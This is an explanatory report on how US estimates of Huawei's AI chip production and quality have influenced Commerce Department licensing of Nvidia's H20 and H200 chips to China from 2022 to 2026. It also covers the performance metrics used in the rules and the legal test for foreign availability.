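# How assessments of China's chip-making capability shape US licensing of AI chips to China

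## AI accelerators, export licences and how US law weighs foreign capability

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors that companies use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Since October 2022, anyone selling advanced AI chips to China has needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. Most of the chips in dispute come from Nvidia, an American designer. Its main Chinese rival is Huawei, a telecommunications company whose AI chips are sold under the name Ascend. US governments have at different times refused, allowed and restricted these sales, and each time the debate was partly about how well Chinese firms could manage without the chips.

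When an exporter applies to ship several thousand Nvidia H200 chips to a Chinese internet company, the official reviewing the application has to compare what would happen if the company got them with what would happen if it didn't. If Huawei could deliver the same number of equally good chips next month, a refusal would lose Nvidia a sale but barely affect the buyer. If Huawei has already sold everything it can make, each H200 would add to the total computing power in China. The official therefore needs to estimate how good Huawei's chips are and how many it can produce, both of which depend on how AI chips are made.

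### Inside an AI chip

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, says the package has two main components. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, holds the data and feeds it to the logic dies. The two sit side by side on an interposer, usually a sheet of silicon with dense copper wiring, because the link between them needs thousands of very short connections. A logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell, for instance, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

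The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's dies. US controls bar Chinese firms from using foreign manufacturers such as TSMC for advanced AI chips, so Huawei must rely on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip manufacturer. Much of what Huawei has sold so far nevertheless came from abroad. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. The domestic source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which at the start of 2026 was still producing too little to supply hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips.

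Besides the controls on finished chips, which limit what China can buy, two other sets of controls limit what it can make. Those limits would remain even if BIS approved every H200 application.

The older of these covers chipmaking equipment, especially the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Without those machines, SMIC cannot get past processes of the 5-to-7-nanometre class. According to Epoch AI's figures, its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A designer can compensate with bigger dies, but these are more likely to contain defects, so yield (the share of dies that work) falls exponentially as area grows. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two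 of about 400 in its successor, the Ascend 950.

The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) restrict a later stage of production, after the dies have been made. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a memory shortage.

This complicates the official's baseline, because what China could make without H200s depends partly on American policy on equipment and memory, and on how well the United States and its allies enforce it. Any forecast of Huawei's output depends on an assumption about smuggled HBM, even if the forecaster does not state it.

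### Total processing performance and the H100-equivalent

US export rules express a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP), a measure that entered the chip controls with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The calculation is short:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

The calculation includes bit length because a chip works faster on shorter, less precise numbers. The Ascend 950 can perform 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Multiplying 1,000 by 8 or 2,000 by 4 gives 8,000, so it doesn't matter which figure Huawei advertises. If a chip's product differs between formats, the highest one counts.

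| Chip | Peak operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 790 | 16 | about 12,700 | 0.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 0.5 |

The H20 is a weakened version of the H200 that Nvidia sold to China before the H200 became available there. In the table, the H200 scores 6.7 times as high as the H20, which fits McGuire's statement that it has over six times the processing power. The 910C's figures are derived from McGuire's remark that it has 80 percent of the H200's TPP. Huawei's 2026 flagship, in the last row, scores well below its 2025 flagship. McGuire takes this as a possible sign that Huawei is struggling to produce advanced chips at home, but the switch to smaller dies that SMIC can make in volume would produce the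 same drop.

The last column gives each chip's TPP as a fraction of that of the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. Analysts use this unit, the H100-equivalent, to add up different kinds of chips, multiplying each chip's fraction by the number of chips. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents.

Both measures cover theoretical arithmetic performance and leave out memory performance. The H200 counts as exactly one H100 although it moves data to and from its memory faster. The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same compute die, and therefore the same TPP, but the 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second and the 950DT has 4. Slower memory does little harm when a model reads a prompt, but it makes a large difference when the model generates an answer, because the chip must then read the model's weights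 over and over. BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200 makes some allowance for this by applying a ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second on memory bandwidth alongside a TPP ceiling of 21,000.

The two measures also omit other factors for which no such correction exists. They ignore how many chips can be linked together, which favours Nvidia in the comparison. Huawei links 384 chips into a single high-speed system, while Nvidia's comparable rack holds 72, and Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei competes best. The measures also ignore software, which favours Huawei. According to McGuire, the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. TPP alone would predict 80 percent.

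### How BIS decides an application

BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and sets out its requirements in the Export Administration Regulations. The licence requirement for H200-class chips is in section 742.6 of those regulations, titled *Regional stability* in the eCFR. The official ground for the control is foreign policy, specifically the stability and military balance of regions.

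Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton issued in 1995, entitles the Departments of Defense, State and Energy to review any licence application submitted to BIS. They have 30 days from receiving an application to recommend approval or denial. If the departments disagree, the case can go through a series of interagency committees and as far as the president.

Reviewers start from the review policy that the regulations prescribe. Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses a licence unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its facts, without presuming refusal or promising approval. Companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect a refusal, so when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved H200-class chips to case-by-case review, the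 bureau predicted about 100 more applications a year.

The easier policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The lawyers Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, point out that the same chips still face a presumption of denial if they are shipped to China from a third country. More powerful chips also remain under a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security amended the section again in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. This matters to the official's comparison because a Chinese company that cannot buy chips might rent computing power abroad instead.

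An applicant for case-by-case review must supply many certifications, on matters such as American supply, security and independent testing. The exporter must report, for example, how many H200s it has shipped to customers in the United States. None of the certifications concerns Chinese alternatives, so the exporter need not describe what the buyer could get from Huawei. The policy leaves any comparison with Chinese chips to the official's discretion.

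### Foreign capability in the statute and the regulations

The first paragraph of the Export Control Reform Act's statement of policy allows export controls only to the extent necessary for certain purposes, including restricting items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country. The third paragraph states that national security requires American leadership in technology, which in turn requires American firms to be competitive in global markets. The sixth, which is the most relevant to foreign capability, states that controls applied by one country alone are generally less effective when the items are "widely available from foreign sources". It adds that the United States should limit such controls to protecting specific national-security and foreign-policy interests.

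Paragraph six fits AI chips surprisingly well, because section 742.6 describes regional-stability controls as ones that only the United States maintains. But the paragraph doesn't define "widely available" or provide a procedure for establishing it, and it allows a unilateral control wherever a specific security interest is at stake. An exporter can quote the paragraph in an application but would find it hard to obtain a licence on that basis.

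A real procedure does exist, in part 768 of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. A company can submit evidence that a controlled product is obtainable elsewhere, and BIS then investigates together with the Departments of Defense and State and the intelligence agencies. For a finding of foreign availability, the product must meet four criteria:

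- the country in question makes it or can get it from a third country;
- the source lies outside US jurisdiction;
- the quantity is sufficient to make the American control ineffective;
- the quality is comparable, in function, technical approach, performance, service life and other relevant respects.

After a finding of foreign availability, the Secretary of Commerce lifts the national-security control or approves the licence, unless there is a foreign-policy reason not to. The president can also override the finding on national-security grounds, initially for six months. During that time, the US government must negotiate with the supplying country to end the availability.

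BIS has used the procedure for a Chinese product. In July 2014 SEMI, a trade association of semiconductor equipment makers, claimed that China already produced a type of plasma etching machine that American firms needed a licence to sell there. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2015), BIS consulted other agencies and exporters, then sent staff to visit a Chinese producer of such machines and a chip factory that was using one. In February 2015 the under secretary in charge of BIS announced that all the criteria were met. BIS proposed that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, drop the item from its list. In May BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the equipment eligible for a licence exception. Section 742.6, as it stood in June 2026, again required a licence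 for China for equipment under the same control-list entry, this time on grounds of regional stability.

There appears to have been no such finding for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Office of Technology Evaluation* page lists only the etching case, but it dates from 2020, before the chip controls began. The stronger evidence is that BIS must publish a notice whenever it opens an assessment, and there is no known notice for AI chips.

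More fundamentally, part 768 does not apply to the H200, because it covers only items under national-security controls and the H200's licence requirement is a regional-stability control. The part is also based on the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress repealed the relevant sections of that Act in 2018, but BIS still publishes the procedure as current.

If the four criteria were applied to the H200, the result would be less obvious than either side of the public argument tends to assume. Ascend chips plainly exist in China, and Huawei is outside US jurisdiction. Whether the chips meet the quality criterion is arguable. The regulation requires the foreign product to have the characteristics in the control-list entry. By McGuire's reckoning, the H200 has nine times the processing power that the controls permit, so an Ascend 950 with half the H200's total processing performance (TPP)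 still has more than four times the limit. But a chip with half the speed and weaker software is hardly "alike" in performance.

For China, part 768 defines a sufficient quantity as one that "meets the military needs of that country", so that American exports would add little to its military potential. Analysts usually compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's, or with the demand of Chinese internet companies, and it looks tiny on either comparison. But China's armed forces presumably need far fewer chips than its internet companies do, so a country could be badly short of AI chips and still meet this criterion. The counterargument is that a strong civilian AI industry is itself military potential. On that view, nearly all of China's demand counts, and the criterion becomes almost impossible to meet.

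Section 744.23(d)(3)(ii) requires case-by-case review when a foreign-made item outside the section's licence requirements "performs the same function" as the American one. It sets no condition on the foreign item's quality or quantity. If it governed H200 sales to China, an exporter could cite almost any Ascend chip to avoid the presumption of denial.

Section 744.23 probably does not govern direct shipments of H200s to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* covers particular uses and users, such as Chinese supercomputers, factories that make advanced chips, and Chinese-owned companies abroad. Direct H200 shipments fall under section 742.6, whose review policy for AI chips has no clause about foreign-made items. That policy takes precedence when an application meets the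 criteria of more than one. For chipmaking equipment, section 742.6 refers reviewers to the standards of section 744.23, which include the clause about foreign-made items. The availability of a Chinese-made substitute is therefore a formal factor in licensing an etching machine for a Chinese factory, but not in licensing an H200.

That leaves the statute's broad language, which critics of H200 sales have also used. In December 2025 Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrats on two committees that oversee export controls, wrote to the head of BIS that approving such licences would be "deeply at odds" with the policy on military potential. They also invoked a power under the Act to demand the applications, approvals and supporting evidence (Office of Congressman Gregory W. Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*,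 2025). If an official has compared the H200 with what Huawei could supply instead, the comparison is most likely in those files, which BIS does not publish.

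## Licensing decisions from 2022 to November 2025

BIS keeps its licence files confidential, so the evidence of how officials judged Chinese capability comes from rules, speeches and testimony. In October 2022 the Biden administration set a technical limit on the chips China could buy and intended to keep it however good Chinese chips became. By the summer of 2025 the Trump administration was defending chip sales by arguing that the limit should change with what Huawei could offer.

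### The October 2022 limit

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced the aim three weeks before the rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had followed a "sliding scale", on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A sliding scale lets China buy better chips as American technology improves, whereas under a fixed limit the gap between what China may buy and what American companies use widens with every new generation of chips.

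On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China and set a presumption of denial. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022) says a chip needed a licence if it could perform 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. The rule gives the first threshold as 4,800, which is 300 multiplied by 16. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scores 4,992 and has a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second, so the control just covered it.

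At an event held by CNAS, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre of CNAS soon asked Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of BIS, whether the restriction would move as cutting-edge chips became old ones. Estevez called the limit a floor and said he expected "to be standing on that floor" (*A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, CNAS, 2022). *Seismic Shift*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, said the aim was to slow China's development dramatically, "if not freeze" it.

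The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the 2022 rule by what the Chinese state did with advanced computing, such as designing nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speeding up military decisions and monitoring its own citizens. It did not rely on an estimate of how many AI chips China could make. The rule still depended on China's weakness in manufacturing, since a control achieves little if the buyer can go elsewhere. If he stopped an American firm from shipping something "ubiquitous in the world", Estevez said, "I'm really not doing anything". A year later, BIS described its 2022 targets as "key gateway items" that Chinese firms needed and that nobody in China made.

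Kendler promised that BIS would consider foreign availability when it reviewed applications, but BIS's published explanation of the presumption of denial covered only the risk that China would use the chips against American interests. The difference mattered little at the time, because there were hardly any equivalent Chinese chips to cite and, as Estevez said, companies don't bother to apply for licences they know they won't get.

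The premise would weaken if Chinese firms learned to make the chips themselves. Asked whether the controls would encourage them to do so, Estevez said he "wouldn't discount Chinese ingenuity and capability". He said BIS had blocked components for Chinese makers of chipmaking tools to slow those companies down. He did not say when China might catch up or give a figure for its output. In 2022, officials used export controls to hold back Chinese progress, and none treated that progress as a reason to sell chips to China.

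### The A800, the H800 and Huawei's phone

Under the 2022 test, a chip needed a licence only if its processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips both reached set thresholds. Nvidia therefore made versions of the A100 and H100 with the same processing speed but slower links. It could sell these versions, the A800 and H800, to China without a licence.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 test | Licence for China under the 2023 test |
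|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* attributes the gap to the test's assumption that AI capability depends on both the power of each chip and the ability to network large numbers of them. A slower link hampers a large cluster, but the H800's processing performance was more than three times BIS's threshold, and Chinese companies could buy as many H800s as Nvidia would sell them.

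In late August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process. The phone was awkward for the administration because Lawfare had described the main goal of the 2022 equipment controls on logic chips as stopping Chinese production short of the 16/14-nanometre level, which is less advanced than 7 nanometres. Radio Free Asia (2023) reported that ten members of Congress, including four House committee chairs, had asked for an explanation.

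Raimondo told a House committee on 19 September that the announcement of Huawei's new phone had upset her, and that the only good news was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale", according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. Two weeks later, she told a Senate committee more bluntly that she needed "different tools" to enforce the controls, according to *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone 'incredibly disturbing'* (Lim, 2023). Raimondo and the members of Congress took the phone as a reason to tighten the controls, though a believer in the foreign-availability argument might have seen it as a first reason to relax them.

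The Bureau of Industry and Security released a stricter rule in October 2023. It dropped link speed from the test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. The rule also added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. Without this measure, a buyer could have matched a restricted chip by combining many smaller ones. A lower tier covered less powerful chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for a die as large as Nvidia's.

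Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just below that tier. *Back to the Future*, an analysis of the chip controls by the research firm Rhodium Group, explains that Nvidia cut the chip's computing power so far that it was poorly suited to training large models. But Nvidia improved the chip's memory, which made it very good at inference, or running trained models.

BIS gave several reasons for the 2023 changes, including that it had learned some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centres abroad. BIS did not list Huawei's phone among its reasons, though the phone may well have added to the pressure on the agency.

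BIS's replies to public comments on the 2022 rule touch on Chinese capability. One commenter predicted that China could probably develop advanced chips for military AI if needed, but slowly and at significant cost. BIS answered that the most advanced weapons depended on such chips, but did not address the prediction. Another commenter said the controls had given Chinese materials suppliers a significant boost. BIS conceded that Chinese firms might fill "potential new voids in the market", said it would monitor them, and asked the public for specific information about what those firms could make.

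### Memory controls and DeepSeek

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the licence requirement to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The same package tightened the equipment controls and added about 140 entities to a restricted list. This time the stated reason was Chinese production itself, and Raimondo presented the package as a way to impair China's ability to make advanced chips at home. The package reflected a judgement that Chinese firms were making progress but still depended on foreign memory. However, China had expected the restriction, and Rhodium Group counts HBM among the inputs that China was able to stockpile because the United States was slow to close loopholes.

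Seven weeks later the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as leading American ones. According to Rhodium Group, some observers thought R1 discredited the central premise of the Biden policy, that limits on chips could secure a lasting American lead in AI. Others pointed out that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy. DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1, so the gap in the 2022 test contributed to its success. R1 was evidence of what Chinese researchers could do with American chips, but it had little bearing on how well Huawei could replace those chips.

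People in the second camp wanted BIS to restrict the H20 as well, because China could use it to run DeepSeek's models for very large numbers of users. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for Commerce Secretary, sounded much like them at first. At his confirmation hearing on 29 January 2025, he complained that DeepSeek had used large quantities of Nvidia chips and found ways around the controls, and said this had to end.

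### The H20 requirement and Kessler's testimony

On 9 April 2025 BIS informed Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip of equivalent performance. Nvidia said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. It also said the government's reason was the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer, a concern unrelated to what Huawei could supply instead.

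The timing suggested another motive, because Trump raised tariffs on Chinese imports to 125 percent on the same day and China had just put seven rare earths under export control. Three months later, BIS had still not issued a final rule to back up the letter, according to Rhodium Group.

The most specific official estimate of Chinese output came from Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor at BIS, at a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing on 12 June 2025 (*Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget*, 2025). The subcommittee's chairman, Bill Huizenga, asked him about reports of China's production capacity, according to Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that covers congressional hearings. Kessler put Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips in 2025 "at or below 200,000" and expected most or all of them to go to companies in China, according to the news report *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip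 Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Some later reports wrongly credit the figure to Lutnick.

Kessler then warned Congress against "a false sense of security". He said China was investing huge amounts in the number and quality of its AI chips and was "catching up quickly".

The figure and the warning can support opposite policies. If Huawei can make only 200,000 chips, most Chinese buyers who are refused an H20 cannot get an Ascend instead, and the refusal leaves China with less computing power. If Huawei is catching up quickly, the refusal will work for a shorter time, and Nvidia may permanently lose customers. Kessler used both to argue for enforcement. He was asking for $303 million, the largest budget in BIS history, and both the controls' success and the growing threat supported his request.

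He did not explain how BIS had arrived at 200,000. Huawei had used two obscure Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, to obtain dies secretly from TSMC. Rhodium Group notes that projections that included those dies reached 700,000 chips or more. An estimate of what Huawei could sell in 2025 might therefore be much higher than an estimate of what China could make without help.

At the same hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks asked whether the administration was using export controls as leverage in trade talks. Kessler had attended the latest round of negotiations with China, in London. He answered that BIS based its controls solely on national security and foreign policy, according to Nimitz Tech's summary.

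### The July reversal

On 10 July 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20.

Lutnick, by then Commerce Secretary, defended the decision on television the next day, describing the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He argued that Chinese companies could build their own chips, so the United States should stay one step ahead of what they could build and keep them buying American ones. Rhodium Group quotes him as saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them.

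David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, put more weight on Huawei's finances. He argued that if Nvidia could not sell in China, Huawei would have a giant market to itself and could use it to grow and compete around the world. In his view, selling a weaker American chip would deny Huawei some of that business without giving China the best technology. A month earlier, he had estimated that China was at most two years behind the United States in chip design.

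Here officials cited Chinese capability as a reason to allow a sale. This reasoning also changed how the limit should be set. As Rhodium Group describes the argument, Nvidia would lose the Chinese market under a fixed limit as soon as Huawei could offer a chip that matched it, so the United States has to let Nvidia sell better chips each time Huawei improves. Estevez's floor was based on what BIS thought dangerous in 2022, whereas Lutnick's limit, one step ahead of Huawei, depends on what Huawei currently sells, so officials in Washington have to keep judging how good Huawei's chips are.

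The H20 easily passed on quality. Huawei's Ascend 910C had more than five times its TPP, although the H20's memory and Nvidia's software made it a better product than that comparison suggests. The case was much weaker on quantity. Kessler's estimate was only a month old, and according to Rhodium Group, one of the most prominent objections to the reversal is that it relied on an overestimate of Huawei's ability to meet China's demand.

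Officials also gave a different explanation, claiming for the first time that the April restriction had always been meant as negotiating leverage. Lutnick suggested that the H20 licences were a concession in return for rare-earth magnets. This contradicted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had assured senators in June that the United States was not trading one for the other, as Rhodium Group notes. Kessler's answer to Meeks is also hard to reconcile with Lutnick's account, because if the licences were granted in exchange for magnets, the administration could have granted them whatever it believed about Huawei.

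The new reasoning also applied only to finished chips. The administration kept its controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM, which were still meant to hold back Chinese manufacturing. Rhodium Group had expected this, since a company competing with Huawei would want Huawei's factories to stay short of tools. BIS also did not raise the 2023 TPP thresholds. The sliding scale appeared in officials' statements and in the licences they promised, but not in the regulations.

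### The 15 percent arrangement and the B30A

In August 2025 Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 to China in exchange for export licences. Trump told reporters on 11 August that he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had negotiated him down. Trump also called the H20 obsolete and said China already had the same thing under a different name.

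That last remark is a sweeping judgement about foreign availability. It supports the sale, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia should pay the Treasury 15 percent of the price. The payment doesn't change the H20's effect on China's capability, which is small if Huawei already supplies an equivalent in sufficient numbers and larger if it does not.

The arrangement was also legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application. At the end of August, Nvidia reported that BIS had issued some licences but that the government had published no regulation to put the 15 percent into effect. Few H20s reached China in any case, because Beijing discouraged companies from buying them.

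Trump had also said on 11 August that he might allow the sale of a Blackwell chip, from Nvidia's newest generation, if Nvidia cut its performance by 30 to 50 percent. Nvidia was already working on a chip for China close to that description, the B30A, which was to have one compute die instead of the full-size Blackwell's two. Before meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on 30 October, Trump suggested they would talk about Blackwell, but afterwards he said they had not. In an interview broadcast on 2 November, he said he would keep the most advanced chips for the United States. Within days, news outlets reported that the White House had told federal agencies it would not permit sales of the B30A.

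Trump's public reason was to keep the best American technology at home, which is close to what Sullivan had said in 2022 and did not involve Huawei. But Lutnick's test would also have led to a refusal, because even half a Blackwell was considerably more than one step ahead of anything Huawei sold. The refusal therefore does not show which policy the administration was following.

The H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell that Trump approved for sale in December, distinguishes better between the two policies. Its processing power is above the 2022 limit but only somewhat greater than that of Huawei's best chip. By McGuire's comparison, it also has 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the B30A, which Trump had refused to approve a month earlier.

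## The decision to license the H200

On 3 December 2025 Jensen Huang discussed export controls with President Trump. Huang told reporters that day that he was unsure whether Beijing would accept the H200 even if Washington relaxed its restrictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). Five days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved customers in China and that the US government would receive 25 percent of the sales. Chinese companies had not been able to buy a chip with this much processing power legally since late 2023, when BIS closed the gap in its rules that had let Nvidia sell them the H800.

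### Estimates of Huawei's strength

The fullest public account of the reasoning for the decision is a Bloomberg story from the day after the announcement, which relied on unnamed sources. The House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted the story's main passages in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, and Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* summarised the rest.

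Officials reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, although Huawei's system used more than five times as many chips. They also concluded that Huawei could produce "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026. BIS would have to establish similar points about quality and quantity to make a formal finding of foreign availability.

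Officials considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to China, which would have ended even the H20 licences, to flooding the market with American chips to "overwhelm" Huawei. Trump chose a middle option, allowing the full-strength H200 but continuing to withhold Blackwell.

How sensible each option looks depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Suppose Chinese companies want 2 million accelerators in a year and Huawei can supply 3 million. Under a ban, every buyer would still get chips and Huawei would get every order, so selling American chips would do the United States little harm and might hurt Huawei. If Huawei can supply only 300,000, a ban would leave most buyers with nothing. Flooding the market would give them 1.7 million chips they could not otherwise get, and would take few sales from Huawei, which could probably still sell everything it made. The case for selling therefore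 depends mainly on the estimate that Huawei can make a few million chips.

That estimate is very high. Six months earlier, Kessler had told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. For both figures to be right, output would have to grow at least tenfold in a year. Bloomberg also noted reports that Huawei was preparing to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, less than a third of even 2 million. Two million 910Cs would equal 1.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's chips that year. Officials may have had intelligence that outside analysts lack, but they have not published any.

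The CloudMatrix comparison raises a different difficulty. Lutnick had said the United States should stay one step ahead of what Chinese companies could build. If Huawei already had a system as good as the NVL72, which is made of Blackwell chips, that test would have allowed sales of Blackwell chips too. Officials may have compared whole systems when they judged Huawei and single chips when they decided what to sell. Or the comparison may have mattered less to the decision than Bloomberg's sources suggested.

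In a vaguer on-the-record statement, White House spokesman Kush Desai told Bloomberg that the administration was committed to "the dominance of the American tech stack" without compromising national security. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, disputed both findings in his letter and asked for a briefing on the underlying analysis by 15 January. The new licensing policy took effect that day.

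### Nvidia's report to the government

Nvidia had also given the government a report about Huawei in 2025, and The Wire China, a news magazine, has reviewed it. Nvidia warned that Huawei's stockpile of chips and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". If the United States kept Nvidia out of China, the company wrote, Huawei's production and sales would soar. Nvidia did not say when this would happen or how much less powerful Huawei's chips were than Nvidia's.

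Nvidia estimated that Huawei had sold between 200,000 and 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and would sell 1 million in 2025. Nvidia expected SMIC to have made more than 700,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of 2026, with production reaching 50,000 a month. It said SMIC would be producing several million of the less advanced 910B by 2027.

A million chips is five times Kessler's figure for the same year, but Kessler estimated how many chips Huawei could produce, while Nvidia estimated how many Huawei would sell. Huawei could sell more than it produced by using the dies it had obtained from TSMC through Sophgo. Nvidia cited Reuters reports that this stockpile amounted to 2 to 3 million chips. The stockpile can raise sales for a year or two, but it is little evidence of how many chips Huawei can sell after that. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on chip policy, thinks the stockpile is evidence that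 Huawei's production capacity in China is limited. If Huawei could produce that many chips in China, he asked The Wire China, "why would they go to TSMC?"

Nvidia's report gave officials no new evidence or modelling of Huawei's capabilities. It used published estimates from CSIS, SemiAnalysis and Wall Street firms including Bernstein and Morgan Stanley. One advantage is that none of these sources sells H200s, but Nvidia chose which estimates to cite from a wide range. SemiAnalysis, for example, also put Huawei's 2025 output of finished chips at only 200,000 to 300,000.

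Even the numbers Nvidia selected do not support its claim about global demand. McGuire calculated that 800,000 910Cs would have 5.3 percent of the processing power of all the chips Nvidia produced in 2025, and on the same basis a million would have less than 7 percent. Heim estimates American production from January 2025 to the end of 2026 at the equivalent of more than 60 million 910Cs, so the whole TSMC stockpile would be at most 5 percent of that. At this scale, Huawei could be an important supplier within China without being able to meet global demand.

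Gregory Allen, an expert on semiconductor export controls who supports them, said there was "no apples-to-apples comparison" between the two companies' chips. He also said Nvidia had damaged its credibility in Congress with claims that were hard to believe. Nvidia declined to comment on the report, but its spokesperson said that leading Chinese models optimised for Chinese hardware proved China could produce competitive AI systems at scale.

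The Wire China credits the pitch, along with Huang's personal diplomacy, with winning the H200 decision. But no direct link is evident in the numbers. Nvidia's figure of 50,000 910Cs a month comes to 600,000 a year, which matches the plan Bloomberg attributed to Huawei and is far below a few million. Someone in the government may have counted the 910Bs that Nvidia expected by 2027, or the TSMC stockpile. The stockpile would be easy to miscount, because each 910C contains two dies, so 3 million dies would make at most 1.5 million chips. This is a guess, since no official has explained where the estimate came from.

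### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Trump's announcement into effect with a rule dated 15 January 2026. To get case-by-case review of a sale to China instead of a presumption of denial, an exporter must first show that the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's TPP is well below that ceiling, at 15,832, but BIS also wanted to admit AMD's MI325X, the other chip it names in the rule. The new TPP ceiling is more than four times the threshold that BIS set in 2022.

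Nvidia must then show that its exports of the H200 to China and Macau will total no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the chip went on sale. BIS describes this cap as a share of shipments in the preamble, but the text of the regulation uses total TPP. The two methods give the same answer for a single model because every unit has the same TPP. The cap also rules out any chip designed only for China, as the B30A was, because Nvidia would have no American shipments of it to count.

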